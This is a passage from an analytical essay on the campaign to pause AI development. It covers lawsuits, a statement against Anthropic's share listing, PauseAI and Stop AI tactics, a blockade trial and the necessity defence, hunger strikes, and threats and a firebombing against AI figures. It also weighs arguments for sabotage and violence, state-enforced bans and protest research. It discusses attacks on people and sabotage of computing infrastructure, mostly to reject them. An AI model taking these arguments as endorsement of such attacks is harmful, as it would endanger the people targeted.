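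Even a failed suit may help the plaintiffs, because the companies may have to hand over internal documents if it gets far enough. The suit has also made Irreplaceable state its demands more precisely. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, now says a freeze must define which work stops, how inspectors check and what happens to violators, none of which was clear from the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The Alliance for Secure AI, which declined to endorse Sanders and Casar's permanent ban, may find an injunction easier to support because a court can lift one when circumstances change.

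### The statement on Anthropic

Most open statements on AI have tried to show that respectable people share a worry, so that others feel free to admit it. The Center for AI Safety's statement "MisAnthropic", published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, instead targeted a single company. It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 initial signatories, and there were more than 1,000 within a week.

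The statement calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power" but does not demand a pause. Tegmark urged investors to think twice before buying the shares. The charge of hypocrisy has some basis. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors each version of Claude helps to build the next, and described this as a competitive advantage. The Center for AI Safety cites the dropped promise to pause and also accuses the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

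Mint notes that supporters of faster AI progress signed alongside people who want to slow it down. The Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow signed the statement, as did Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI. People can sign because they think Anthropic is reckless or because they resent its lobbying for regulation, so the list is poor evidence of support for a moratorium.

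In the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the organisers explain why they singled out Anthropic, which many people consider the most careful AI company. They argue that this reputation protects it from criticism by safety groups, many of which depend on money from people connected with the company. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, so the stock-market listing could make this dependence worse.

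Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The statement came too late to influence many large investors, who usually place their orders before trading begins. If it has an effect, it is more likely to be on legislators and on researchers deciding where to work.

### Quiet influence or a mass movement

For years, most people who worried about catastrophic AI tried to influence decisions from the inside. They took safety jobs at the companies, advised officials and wrote policy papers rather than organizing street protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act.

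These measures also proved fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has delayed parts of its law. No large group of voters was likely to be angry about either decision. Felix De Simone, a PauseAI US organiser who used to work on environmental policy, adds that insiders trust the companies too much. He thinks some insiders still divide AI companies into good and bad when all are in the same race. Safety researchers who work inside a company may also improve its reputation while it carries on as before.

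The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would make things worse. He expects crude slogans to take it over, and he expects it to end up backing unworkable policies while careful organisations get the blame for "crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, similarly worries about allies who misunderstand the problem. His example is data centres' water use, where the two camps cannot agree even on the facts.

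The autumn's protests partly support Leicht and Nguyen's argument. Outside OpenAI on 20 October, people carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, about 30 people protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York, and police arrested several of them. Their banners called for a freeze on AI, an end to wars and the abolition of the US immigration enforcement agency, according to the Arabic news site Elbadil. A Republican worried about superintelligence might not feel welcome there. De Simone himself says the movement absolutely must avoid the partisan divide that has hampered climate policy in America.

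Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks the experts underestimate the public. She points out that climate groups use different methods and disagree about a great deal, but they form one movement because they all want to limit warming. Groups campaigning on AI have no such shared goal. A screenwriter who wants control over studios' use of AI and a researcher who fears extinction could each get what they want without the other getting anything. Rogers suggests that the groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, and a freeze may be the closest they have so far.

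Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined a small group working on Parliament with broad popular support. But that campaign took twenty years to win the 1807 law against the trade, and the law that ended slavery in most of the empire came 26 years later. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within five years would need to succeed much faster.

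Lobbying and protest depend on each other more than the argument over tactics suggests. ControlAI's briefings would be more persuasive if legislators were also hearing from voters, and a protest can't produce the text of a treaty. PauseAI accepts this and leaves most of the drafting to groups like MIRI. The main conflict is over reputation, because a lobbyist can lose access to officials when protesters with similar views behave badly.

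### Why Stop AI left PauseAI

Stop AI's founders split from PauseAI over whether to break the law. PauseAI forbids its members from doing anything illegal in its name. PauseAI US repeated its commitment to nonviolence and lawful protest in November 2025, after OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat linked to a Stop AI member.

PauseAI bases its position on strategy as much as principle. It follows the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a successful movement needs four roles: ordinary citizens who accept the cause, organisers who bring them together, reformers who work inside institutions, and rebels who force the issue onto the public agenda. PauseAI wants to be the organiser. Its marches are meant to look respectable enough for a lawyer or a retired teacher to join. If the group blocked doors, it would look like a rebel and lose the "worthiness" in Tilly's list. It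 thinks this risk is growing because parts of the industry are trying to portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents.

Moyer's scheme still requires someone to play the rebel, and PauseAI says the roles depend on one another. PauseAI therefore objects to playing that role itself, and to allies who it expects would encourage violence or undermine its aims. Its position leaves room for a group like Stop AI, provided the public can tell the two apart.

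Stop AI thinks the danger is too close to rely on lawful protest alone. At its press conference, David Krueger, an AI researcher whose organisation Evitable is loosely affiliated with the group, urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately. He compared the companies to someone holding a gun to everybody's head and expecting people to lie down. Members also break the law for publicity. Suffragettes and civil rights campaigners used their arrests to publicise their cause, and a trial lets activists present evidence and call witnesses. This works only if they act openly and accept the punishment. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, said before her trial that she was willing to accept the consequences and was "just focused on getting the message out".

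### The blockade and the trial

On 22 February 2025, Kaufmyn and other Stop AI members locked a chain on the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. The police told them that they were on private property and could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reports that they refused to move, so officers cut the chain and cited them. Transformer reports that police arrested three people that day, including Guido Reichstadter, one of the group's founders.

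The police have arrested several Stop AI members for similar protests since 2024, but Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, was the first to stand trial in San Francisco. Her defense wanted Altman to testify about the dangers of AI, and in autumn 2025 someone from the public defender's office walked on stage at one of his public events to hand him a subpoena. A court quashed the subpoena in December, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports.

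Stuart Russell testified for the defence, but in 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". The judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Kaufmyn's lawyer attributed the dismissal to concerns about free speech.

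Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. The judge sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, along with fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She went to jail on 14 August, the first person anywhere to be jailed for protesting against AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026).

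The case had mixed results as publicity. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at Stop AI's press conference on the first morning of the trial, and only about 20 members came. The jail sentence attracted much more attention, including reports in Britain and Israel, whereas a fine would probably have gone almost unnoticed.

Stop AI has since begun demonstrating outside San Francisco's City Hall because, in Kaufmyn's words, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". City supervisors cannot ban AI development nationwide, but the change brings Stop AI closer to PauseAI's view that campaigners should direct their pressure at governments.

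### The necessity defence

Kaufmyn's lawyer relied on necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent something worse. The textbook example is breaking into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instructions, defendants have to prove that it is more likely than not that:

- they acted in an emergency to prevent serious harm to themselves or someone else
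- they had no adequate legal alternative
- they did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided
- they believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm
- a reasonable person would have believed so too
- they had not substantially contributed to the emergency themselves

Russell's testimony could help with some of this. If one of the best-known scientists in the field thinks AI may cause human extinction, a jury could find that fear reasonable. Blocking a door for a few hours is also a small harm compared with extinction.

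The other requirements are much harder to meet. OpenAI trains its models in data centres far from its offices, and 22 February was a Saturday, so a chain on the front door could hardly have delayed a training run. Kaufmyn also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk. The Israeli news site ynet reports that the jury was not convinced that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

Judges can exclude this argument when the defence has too little evidence for one of its elements, so many protesters never get to present it to a jury. The best-known American ruling is *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which involved protesters who had disrupted a federal tax office in Arizona because they opposed American involvement in El Salvador. The appeals court distinguished between breaking a law to challenge that law, as black students did when they sat at segregated lunch counters, and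 breaking an unrelated law to protest against something else. It called the latter indirect civil disobedience and held that necessity can never excuse it, because a lawful government policy does not count as a harm in the legal sense, the protest cannot end the policy by itself, and citizens can always petition Congress.

Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law, so her blockade was indirect in this sense. *Schoon* binds only federal courts in the western states, and her case was in a state court, but the same reasoning applies well to AI. Developing a more capable model is legal, so only a change in the law or in a company's policy would stop it, and a blockade can help only by persuading someone to make that change. The argument about legal alternatives is weaker, because petitioning Congress would not help if the protesters are right that the catastrophe will come before Congress acts.

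Protesters occasionally succeed with a necessity defense. In 2018 a Boston judge accepted it from 13 people who had obstructed construction of a gas pipeline, although prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions, so nobody risked jail. A defendant who blocked an AI company's door today could cite the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months as evidence of an emergency. But Congress now has bills to pause frontier AI, which makes it harder to claim that there is no lawful way to seek a halt.

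### The hunger strikes of September 2025

A hunger strike breaks no law, but like open lawbreaking it relies on the idea that people take a warning more seriously when someone suffers for it. In September 2025 Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the risk of extinction and call for an end to AI development. After 30 days Amodei had not replied, and Reichstadter stopped because his body was starting to shut down.

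Michael Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. He was inspired by Gandhi and frustrated after a short PauseAI protest. He told Transformer that companies respond to people who come back every day and are "actually being annoying". He demanded less than Reichstadter, asking Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. A few other activists, including some in India, also fasted that autumn.

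No company changed its plans in response. The strikes got press coverage, and Trazzi later founded Stop the AI Race, which organised the treaty marches a year later. Hassabis expressed conditional support for a pause at Davos in January 2026, which was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that the fast influenced him.

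## Sabotage and violence: who rejects them, and on what grounds

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether to block doors, but both reject violence. Sabotage is deliberate damage to property or systems, while violence harms or threatens people. A few writers have suggested sabotage to slow AI, but hardly anyone in the debate defends private violence. The subject was hypothetical until November 2025, when a threat closed OpenAI's offices.

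### Threats and attacks since November 2025

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. People who called the police that day said Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people" (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Stop AI alleged in a statement, reprinted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that Kirchner had assaulted another member earlier that week for refusing to give him access to funds. It also said that he had renounced nonviolence and that the member feared he might get a weapon and use it on AI company employees. Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI, then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. No attack followed, and nobody has established what he intended.

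At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman was inside, but the fire went out by itself and nobody was hurt, according to Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026). About an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside.

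Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and admitted to the attempt on Altman, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The document also referred to "our impending extinction", The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports.

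Moreno-Gama faces state charges that include the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal charges over the firebomb. He has pleaded not guilty to all of them. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis. She accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" to win the support of a billionaire, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether the evidence justifies a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though Ward was not seeking that. In late October Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?*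 (2026) reported his not-guilty pleas but no verdict.

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. The attacker left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a $500 million data centre in his district, which residents opposed because of its water and energy use and pollution. Police had arrested nobody by October. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, classified both April attacks as terrorism in a study also described by Exame, but found no link between them and no organisation behind them.

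Two other incidents do not belong on this list on the available evidence. Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a gun, and The Advocate reports no connection to AI. In Arizona, a 23-year-old man faces trial in March 2027 for allegedly trying to blow up electrical equipment that serves data centres. The fire in June 2026 caused $150,000 of damage, and he was the only person burned. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) gives no motive.

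Of these attacks, only the one on Altman's home has a documented link to fear of extinction. The Indianapolis shooting seems to have stemmed from a local planning dispute. *Beyond Misuse*, an analysis published in April by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggests that the spread of AI may be creating grievances that do not fit the familiar categories of terrorism. That may be right, but two attacks are very little evidence of a trend.

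### Disavowals and rules on speech

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. But he had used both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he joined its Discord chat server two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none explicitly calling for violence. One from December 2025 read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Campaigners often write such things, usually about a petition or a march, so a moderator would have had little reason to report it.

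Several months before the attack, he introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it gave him a firm "yes" and that he then stopped using the forum.

A ban on talk of violence stops members of a group from encouraging each other to commit it, and protects the group's reputation. But it gives someone considering violence a reason to leave, and then nobody in the group can talk him out of it or notice that he is getting worse. Moderators could ask such a person why he is raising the subject, and agree in advance on when to call the police. Personal contact seems to have worked better in Kirchner's case. People who knew him recognised the danger, and the AI researcher David Krueger phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.

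Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages. Moreno-Gama had no official role, and the Discord server where he posted was separate from the group's organising channels. Stop AI says its current leaders are committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements". Valerie Sizemore, one of them, thinks peaceful protest matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

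PauseAI forbids all illegal acts in its name, so it hardly needs to decide whether nonviolence rules out property damage. Stop AI breaks the law but treats attacks on property as violence. Krueger also prefers this broad definition, though he thinks harming people is clearly different. Much of the public would call arson violent even if activists didn't, and a fire meant for an empty building can kill someone. Owners may also use force to defend their property. Krueger would exclude graffiti, which involves no force.

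PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman "morally wrong", not just harmful to the cause, and says the group would consider personal attacks unethical even if they helped. This commitment is firmer than a strategic one, since someone who avoids violence only because it fails might reconsider after hearing of a case where it worked.

### The case for damaging property

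*Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible), listed nine tactics that people worried about AI could use. Most came from the British climate movement, and they ranged from pickets and marches to sabotage of computing infrastructure. The post argued that disruption attracts publicity and forces people to think about a problem they would rather ignore, which may eventually lead to a law. It also argued that a moratorium on AI would probably be easier to win than one on new fossil fuel projects, because AI companies were fewer and perhaps less powerful. That argument is weaker now that several AI companies are worth more than most oil companies.

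The post gave no separate defence of sabotage. Readers looking for one usually turn to *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), in which Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, criticises the climate movement's strict commitment to nonviolence. Malm argues that movements now remembered as peaceful often had members who destroyed property, such as the British suffragettes, who smashed windows and burned empty buildings. He thinks decades of peaceful climate protest have failed to stop investment in fossil fuels, and that property damage would make such investment riskier. He accepts that destroying property is a kind of violence, but considers it far less serious than hurting people because objects cannot suffer. He rejects violence against people.

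Malm's argument transfers poorly to AI. Campaigners had been pressing governments on climate for about thirty years when he wrote, whereas the public campaign for an AI moratorium is less than four years old. Closing one coal plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere if nothing replaces it, but if someone delays one AI company, its competitors can reach the same point soon afterwards, and the less careful ones may gain the most. A commenter on the forum similarly observed that even clumsy climate laws usually reduce emissions somewhat, while clumsy AI laws might not reduce the danger at all.

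AI infrastructure is also harder to damage without harming other people. Hospitals, emergency services and many businesses unconnected to frontier AI rely on commercial data centres. Damaging these centres could make the people who depend on them suffer, although Malm is right that objects themselves can't.

### Acting alone on a contested judgment

The commenter on the forum raised another problem, the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose many people are considering the same drastic act, and any one of them can carry it out alone. Even if nearly all of them correctly judge it harmful, the act still happens if one person misjudges it. If 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. The sensible rule is therefore to discuss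 a drastic act with people who disagree, and to treat their reluctance as evidence against it.

The commenter worried that a blockade of OpenAI's offices might make engineers hostile to safety work or make the whole subject look crazy. The author replied by asking whether climate protest had done more harm than good. That is a fair challenge when it comes to blockades, since protesters can stop and apologise if one goes badly. Killing someone can't be undone, so the curse is a far stronger argument against violence than against blockades.

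Krueger's first practical objections are that an attack would help critics discredit everyone who wants a pause and would give governments an excuse to suppress lawful dissent. It might also lead governments to treat AI mainly as a matter of national security. Officials would then share less with the public and with other countries, when a verified halt needs them to share more. Both MIRI's and Amodei's plans depend on outsiders entering places where companies build AI, and a company that feared attacks would have good reason to keep its sites secret and its staff anonymous.

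Violence also destroys trust between people who would have to cooperate. Many employees of AI companies have called for tools to slow development, some have endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill, and others might report an employer that broke the rules. They are unlikely to help a movement whose supporters threaten their colleagues. PauseAI says its strategy is founded on trust and dialogue among citizens, politicians and the industry, so an attack would hurt it more than it would hurt a group that had given up on the companies.

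### The charge that believers ought to favour violence

Critics sometimes say that anyone who really believed AI was about to kill everyone would be attacking AI companies. They conclude either that the believers are insincere or that their beliefs are dangerous. On this reasoning, harming a few people to save about eight billion looks justified, and most people accept that people may use force against an attacker to protect others.

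Ethicists who write about defensive force and war usually hold that even a large threat justifies force only if force is a last resort, is proportionate to the harm it prevents, and has a reasonable prospect of success.

Proportionality is the easiest of the three tests to satisfy for someone who believes AI could cause extinction, because averting extinction would outweigh almost any harm to individuals. But that person could then justify nearly any crime by multiplying eight billion lives by even a small probability of saving them. A one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction would save eight people on average, and nobody can tell whether an act has reduced the risk by that much or increased it by the same amount.

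The prospect of success matters so much because of that uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack had a 1% chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point and a 5% chance of raising it by one point because governments turned against a treaty. On average the attack would raise the risk by 0.04 percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, that amounts to over three million expected deaths, on top of the people it harmed directly. Higher stakes make the attack worse, because they multiply the damage from backfiring as well as the benefit. Someone who believes extinction is near therefore needs separate evidence that violence is more likely to help than to hurt.

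An attack on one company or executive would probably hurt the campaign for a moratorium, because it would leave the other companies working and make the governments that could stop them all less willing to listen. The broader evidence on violent and nonviolent campaigns, which Krueger thinks favours nonviolence, comes mostly from struggles for independence or regime change.

Violence also fails the test of last resort at present. Bills in Congress would pause frontier AI, a lawsuit seeks to freeze it, and about two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in an FLI poll. A short deadline wouldn't make violence more likely to succeed, even if these peaceful routes take years and disaster is possible within months, as Amodei has warned. If only a decision by the American and Chinese governments could work in time, people who fear that deadline should spend their time making that decision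 more likely.

Some people reject violence without any such calculation. They believe one may not kill a person to influence someone else, even to save many lives, and that an engineer who sincerely thinks their work makes AI safer is not comparable to a gunman who may be killed to stop an attack. Many philosophers who hold this view make an exception for catastrophes, of which extinction would be the clearest case. For them, the prohibition on violence depends partly on the evidence that violence would fail. That evidence is strong, but PauseAI's simpler rule is more reliable in practice, because a desperate person is likely to misjudge whether the exception applies.

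The accusation of insincerity fails because many people believe that abortion is murder or that climate change will kill millions, and very few of them attack anyone. Krueger acknowledges that some opponents of abortion have bombed clinics. He guesses that movements usually turn violent after the authorities use violence against their members, and less often because of what they believe. If he is right, harsh treatment of peaceful protesters is more likely to lead to violence than frightening predictions are.

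### Whether alarming language incites attacks

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks predictions of extinction are dangerous. She told Goldman that if prominent people keep saying the end is near, nobody should be surprised when a follower resorts to "extreme action". She thinks apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody tells them to be violent, and she regards the 2025 lockdown at OpenAI as a warning that campaigners ignored. An essay in Techdirt also uses Kirchner's case to argue that abstract fears of AI can turn into threats against the people who build it. After the attack on his home, Altman called anxiety about the technology "justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", according to Tech Digest.

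Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on violent opposition to technology, warns against grouping people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He advises governments and companies to engage with critics of AI. He says the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, objected to how employers introduced the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. That history only partly supports him, because it also suggests that a grievance can lead to violence without apocalyptic language.

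Krueger calls the accusation that extinction warnings incite violence a double standard. If such warnings are incitement, the heads of AI companies are guilty of it too. PauseAI's statement quotes Altman's remark that if people get AI wrong, "it could be lights out for all of us". And if the risk is real, staying silent also harms people. Doctors and climate scientists frighten some vulnerable people too, and few would ask them to hide their findings.

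The document that police found on Moreno-Gama makes it plausible that fear of extinction influenced his choice of victim. It is less clear how far that fear caused the attack, since millions of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, and if a court accepts this, the influence of the fear will be harder to separate from that of his illness.

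Still, campaigners control how they phrase a warning. Saying that superintelligence might kill everyone is a claim about risk that others can check and dispute, whereas calling particular people murderers tells an unstable listener whom to blame. Krueger's comparison of AI companies to someone holding a gun to everybody's head is unfortunate because he used it to recommend nonviolent action, yet most people believe they may use force against a gunman. Campaigners could drop such comparisons without weakening their case for a treaty.

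### When states use force

Some people who reject private violence want governments to be ready to use force. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. The article caused an uproar, and many readers took it as a call for terrorism. Yudkowsky has since said that he was describing how states would enforce an agreement, and that he opposes violence by individuals.

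MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 put the idea into legal language. That year Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes something quite different, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which rival states deter each other from seizing control through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate.

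| Proposal | Who could use force | What would trigger it | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article | Countries enforcing a worldwide ban | A country building a forbidden computing cluster | Few; he accepts some risk of nuclear war |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Any member | Credible evidence that a country or group, even outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence | Sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies; minimum harm to civilians; a public statement of when the action will end |
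| MAIM | Any rival state | A bid for dominance through AI | Fear of retaliation, and steps that governments make known in advance |

MAIM does not require a moratorium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that one would hold without verification, and their strategy would let ordinary AI development continue. They claim that MAIM already describes how the great powers would behave, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. One difficulty is that nobody has agreed when an AI project becomes a bid for dominance, whereas nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable. A nervous government might therefore attack a project that its rival considered routine.

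### Whether the two positions are consistent

People commonly accept force by the police and condemn vigilantes, and these positions are consistent. A state can publish its rules in advance, apply them to everyone and answer to courts or voters for its mistakes. Anyone can avoid the force by obeying the rules. Victims of private violence have no such protection, because each attacker makes up the rules alone. Governments are also more likely to succeed, because a coalition that includes the US and China could stop AI development in most of the world, which no private group could do.

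That defence fits enforcement among members of a treaty, who have agreed to the rules, but it is weaker when the target is a country that never joined. The United Nations Charter forbids states to attack each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. In its draft, MIRI relies on self-defence, arguing that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Most international lawyers would probably object that self-defence requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one. Israel gave a similar reason for bombing an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

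The attack may not have worked. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons programme. A bombed AI project might similarly restart where inspectors could not find it, and computer files are easier to hide than a reactor. It is therefore uncertain whether even a state's attack would succeed.

Proportionality is a harder test for states than for individuals because states can do much more damage. A strike on a nuclear power could kill millions if it led to war. Yudkowsky accepts some of that risk because he thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would leave survivors. Someone who put the risk from AI at 5% could support a treaty and its inspections and still find Yudkowsky's priorities reckless.

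MAIM is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a ban on private violence. Each government would decide alone when a rival had gone too far and act without an agreed rule or an outside judge, much as a vigilante does. Its defenders can reply that states already spy on and sabotage each other, so planning for this makes war less likely. That is a reason to manage the danger, but it doesn't make the sabotage any more legitimate.

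Someone who rejects all violence would have to oppose the use of force in all three proposals and rely on sanctions and trade restrictions alone to enforce a treaty. PauseAI has not said in its treaty proposal whether members could use force against a country that refused to stop. It objects morally to attacks by individuals, so it could take either position, but a government negotiating the treaty would need to know which.

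## Whether disruptive tactics help or harm a cause

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree partly about how people react when protesters break the law. PauseAI expects a blockade to make everyone who wants a pause look disreputable, while Stop AI expects it to make people listen. Social scientists have studied both reactions, mostly in the climate movement. They have also looked for a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme groups change support for its moderate ones. Moderates gain support if they look reasonable by comparison, and lose it if people blame them for what the radicals do.

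### Attention and sympathy

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) describes six experiments in which people considered protests of varying severity. The causes included animal rights and opposition to abortion, and the more extreme protesters blocked highways or vandalised property. Participants consistently supported a movement less when its protesters were more extreme. In five of the six experiments they also supported its cause less, largely regardless of their politics or earlier views.

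Extreme tactics get more publicity than a quiet march but can reduce public support, and activists may not notice that loss. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, a 2017 version of the research, found that activists were willing to use such tactics because they thought these would win the public over.

Other researchers agree that protesters lose sympathy but doubt that their cause does. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, wrote in The Week's *Just Stop Oil* that among British, American and Polish participants, lowering support for protesters had no effect on support for their demands. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies with a similar result, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in the UK. A blockade with spray paint made participants think worse of the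 activists than a peaceful rally did, but no worse of climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) also found that people disliked mass obstruction without turning against the climate cause.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports contrary results from a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. People who learned about extreme protests were less supportive of the activists, less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies than a control group. These declines were larger when the protests were more extreme.

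These findings conflict less than they seem to. An experiment that splits 511 people into two groups will usually miss an effect smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The French experiment could detect much smaller effects. A disruptive protest probably reduces sympathy for the protesters a good deal and sympathy for their cause a little.

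James Ozden, in a critique quoted in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that every participant in the experiments sees a protest, whereas outside them far more people hear about a radical action than a moderate one. His argument is good if hearing about a blockade makes people like the cause slightly more, but if it makes them like the cause less, as in France, wider coverage does more harm. Attention could still help by moving an issue up the political agenda without changing anyone's mind.

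### Whether radicals help moderates

Stop AI could lose public sympathy and still increase support for PauseAI. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this idea in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about one group, whose demands and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone. The first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or used extreme tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the extreme tactics were blocking meat companies' offices and throwing animal blood. In the climate experiment, they were throwing stones at oil workers' cars.

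The table gives average support for the moderate group. The two experiments used different scales.

| Experiment | First group's demands | First group peaceful | First group extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | Moderate | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights | Radical | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate | Moderate | 68.44 | 73.52 |
| Climate | Radical | 70.19 | 72.80 |

When one group used extreme tactics, support for a more moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in each experiment, a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, support for the group using those tactics fell about four times as much. In both experiments, the moderates gained less when the other group also had radical demands. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a poor sign for Stop AI, which combines blockades with a demand for a permanent ban.

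Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours a positive result, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession. In real life, someone might hear about a blockade in March and PauseAI in June, and remember only that AI protesters block doors. The experiments also compared an extreme group with a second peaceful group, so they don't show what would happen if the extreme group did not exist.

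The French researchers looked for the same benefit to a moderate group and did not find it. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results. Radicals raised support for moderates in an experiment about sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants), but in one about fracking in the United States (455) they mainly lost support themselves. This research offers little evidence for PauseAI's fear that radicals will damage its standing. But Simpson and colleagues warn that opponents could reverse the benefit to moderates by convincing people that the two groups are the same.

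### Just Stop Oil

The British group Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, gave researchers a chance to study real protests. It wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects, and became famous for throwing soup at a Van Gogh painting.

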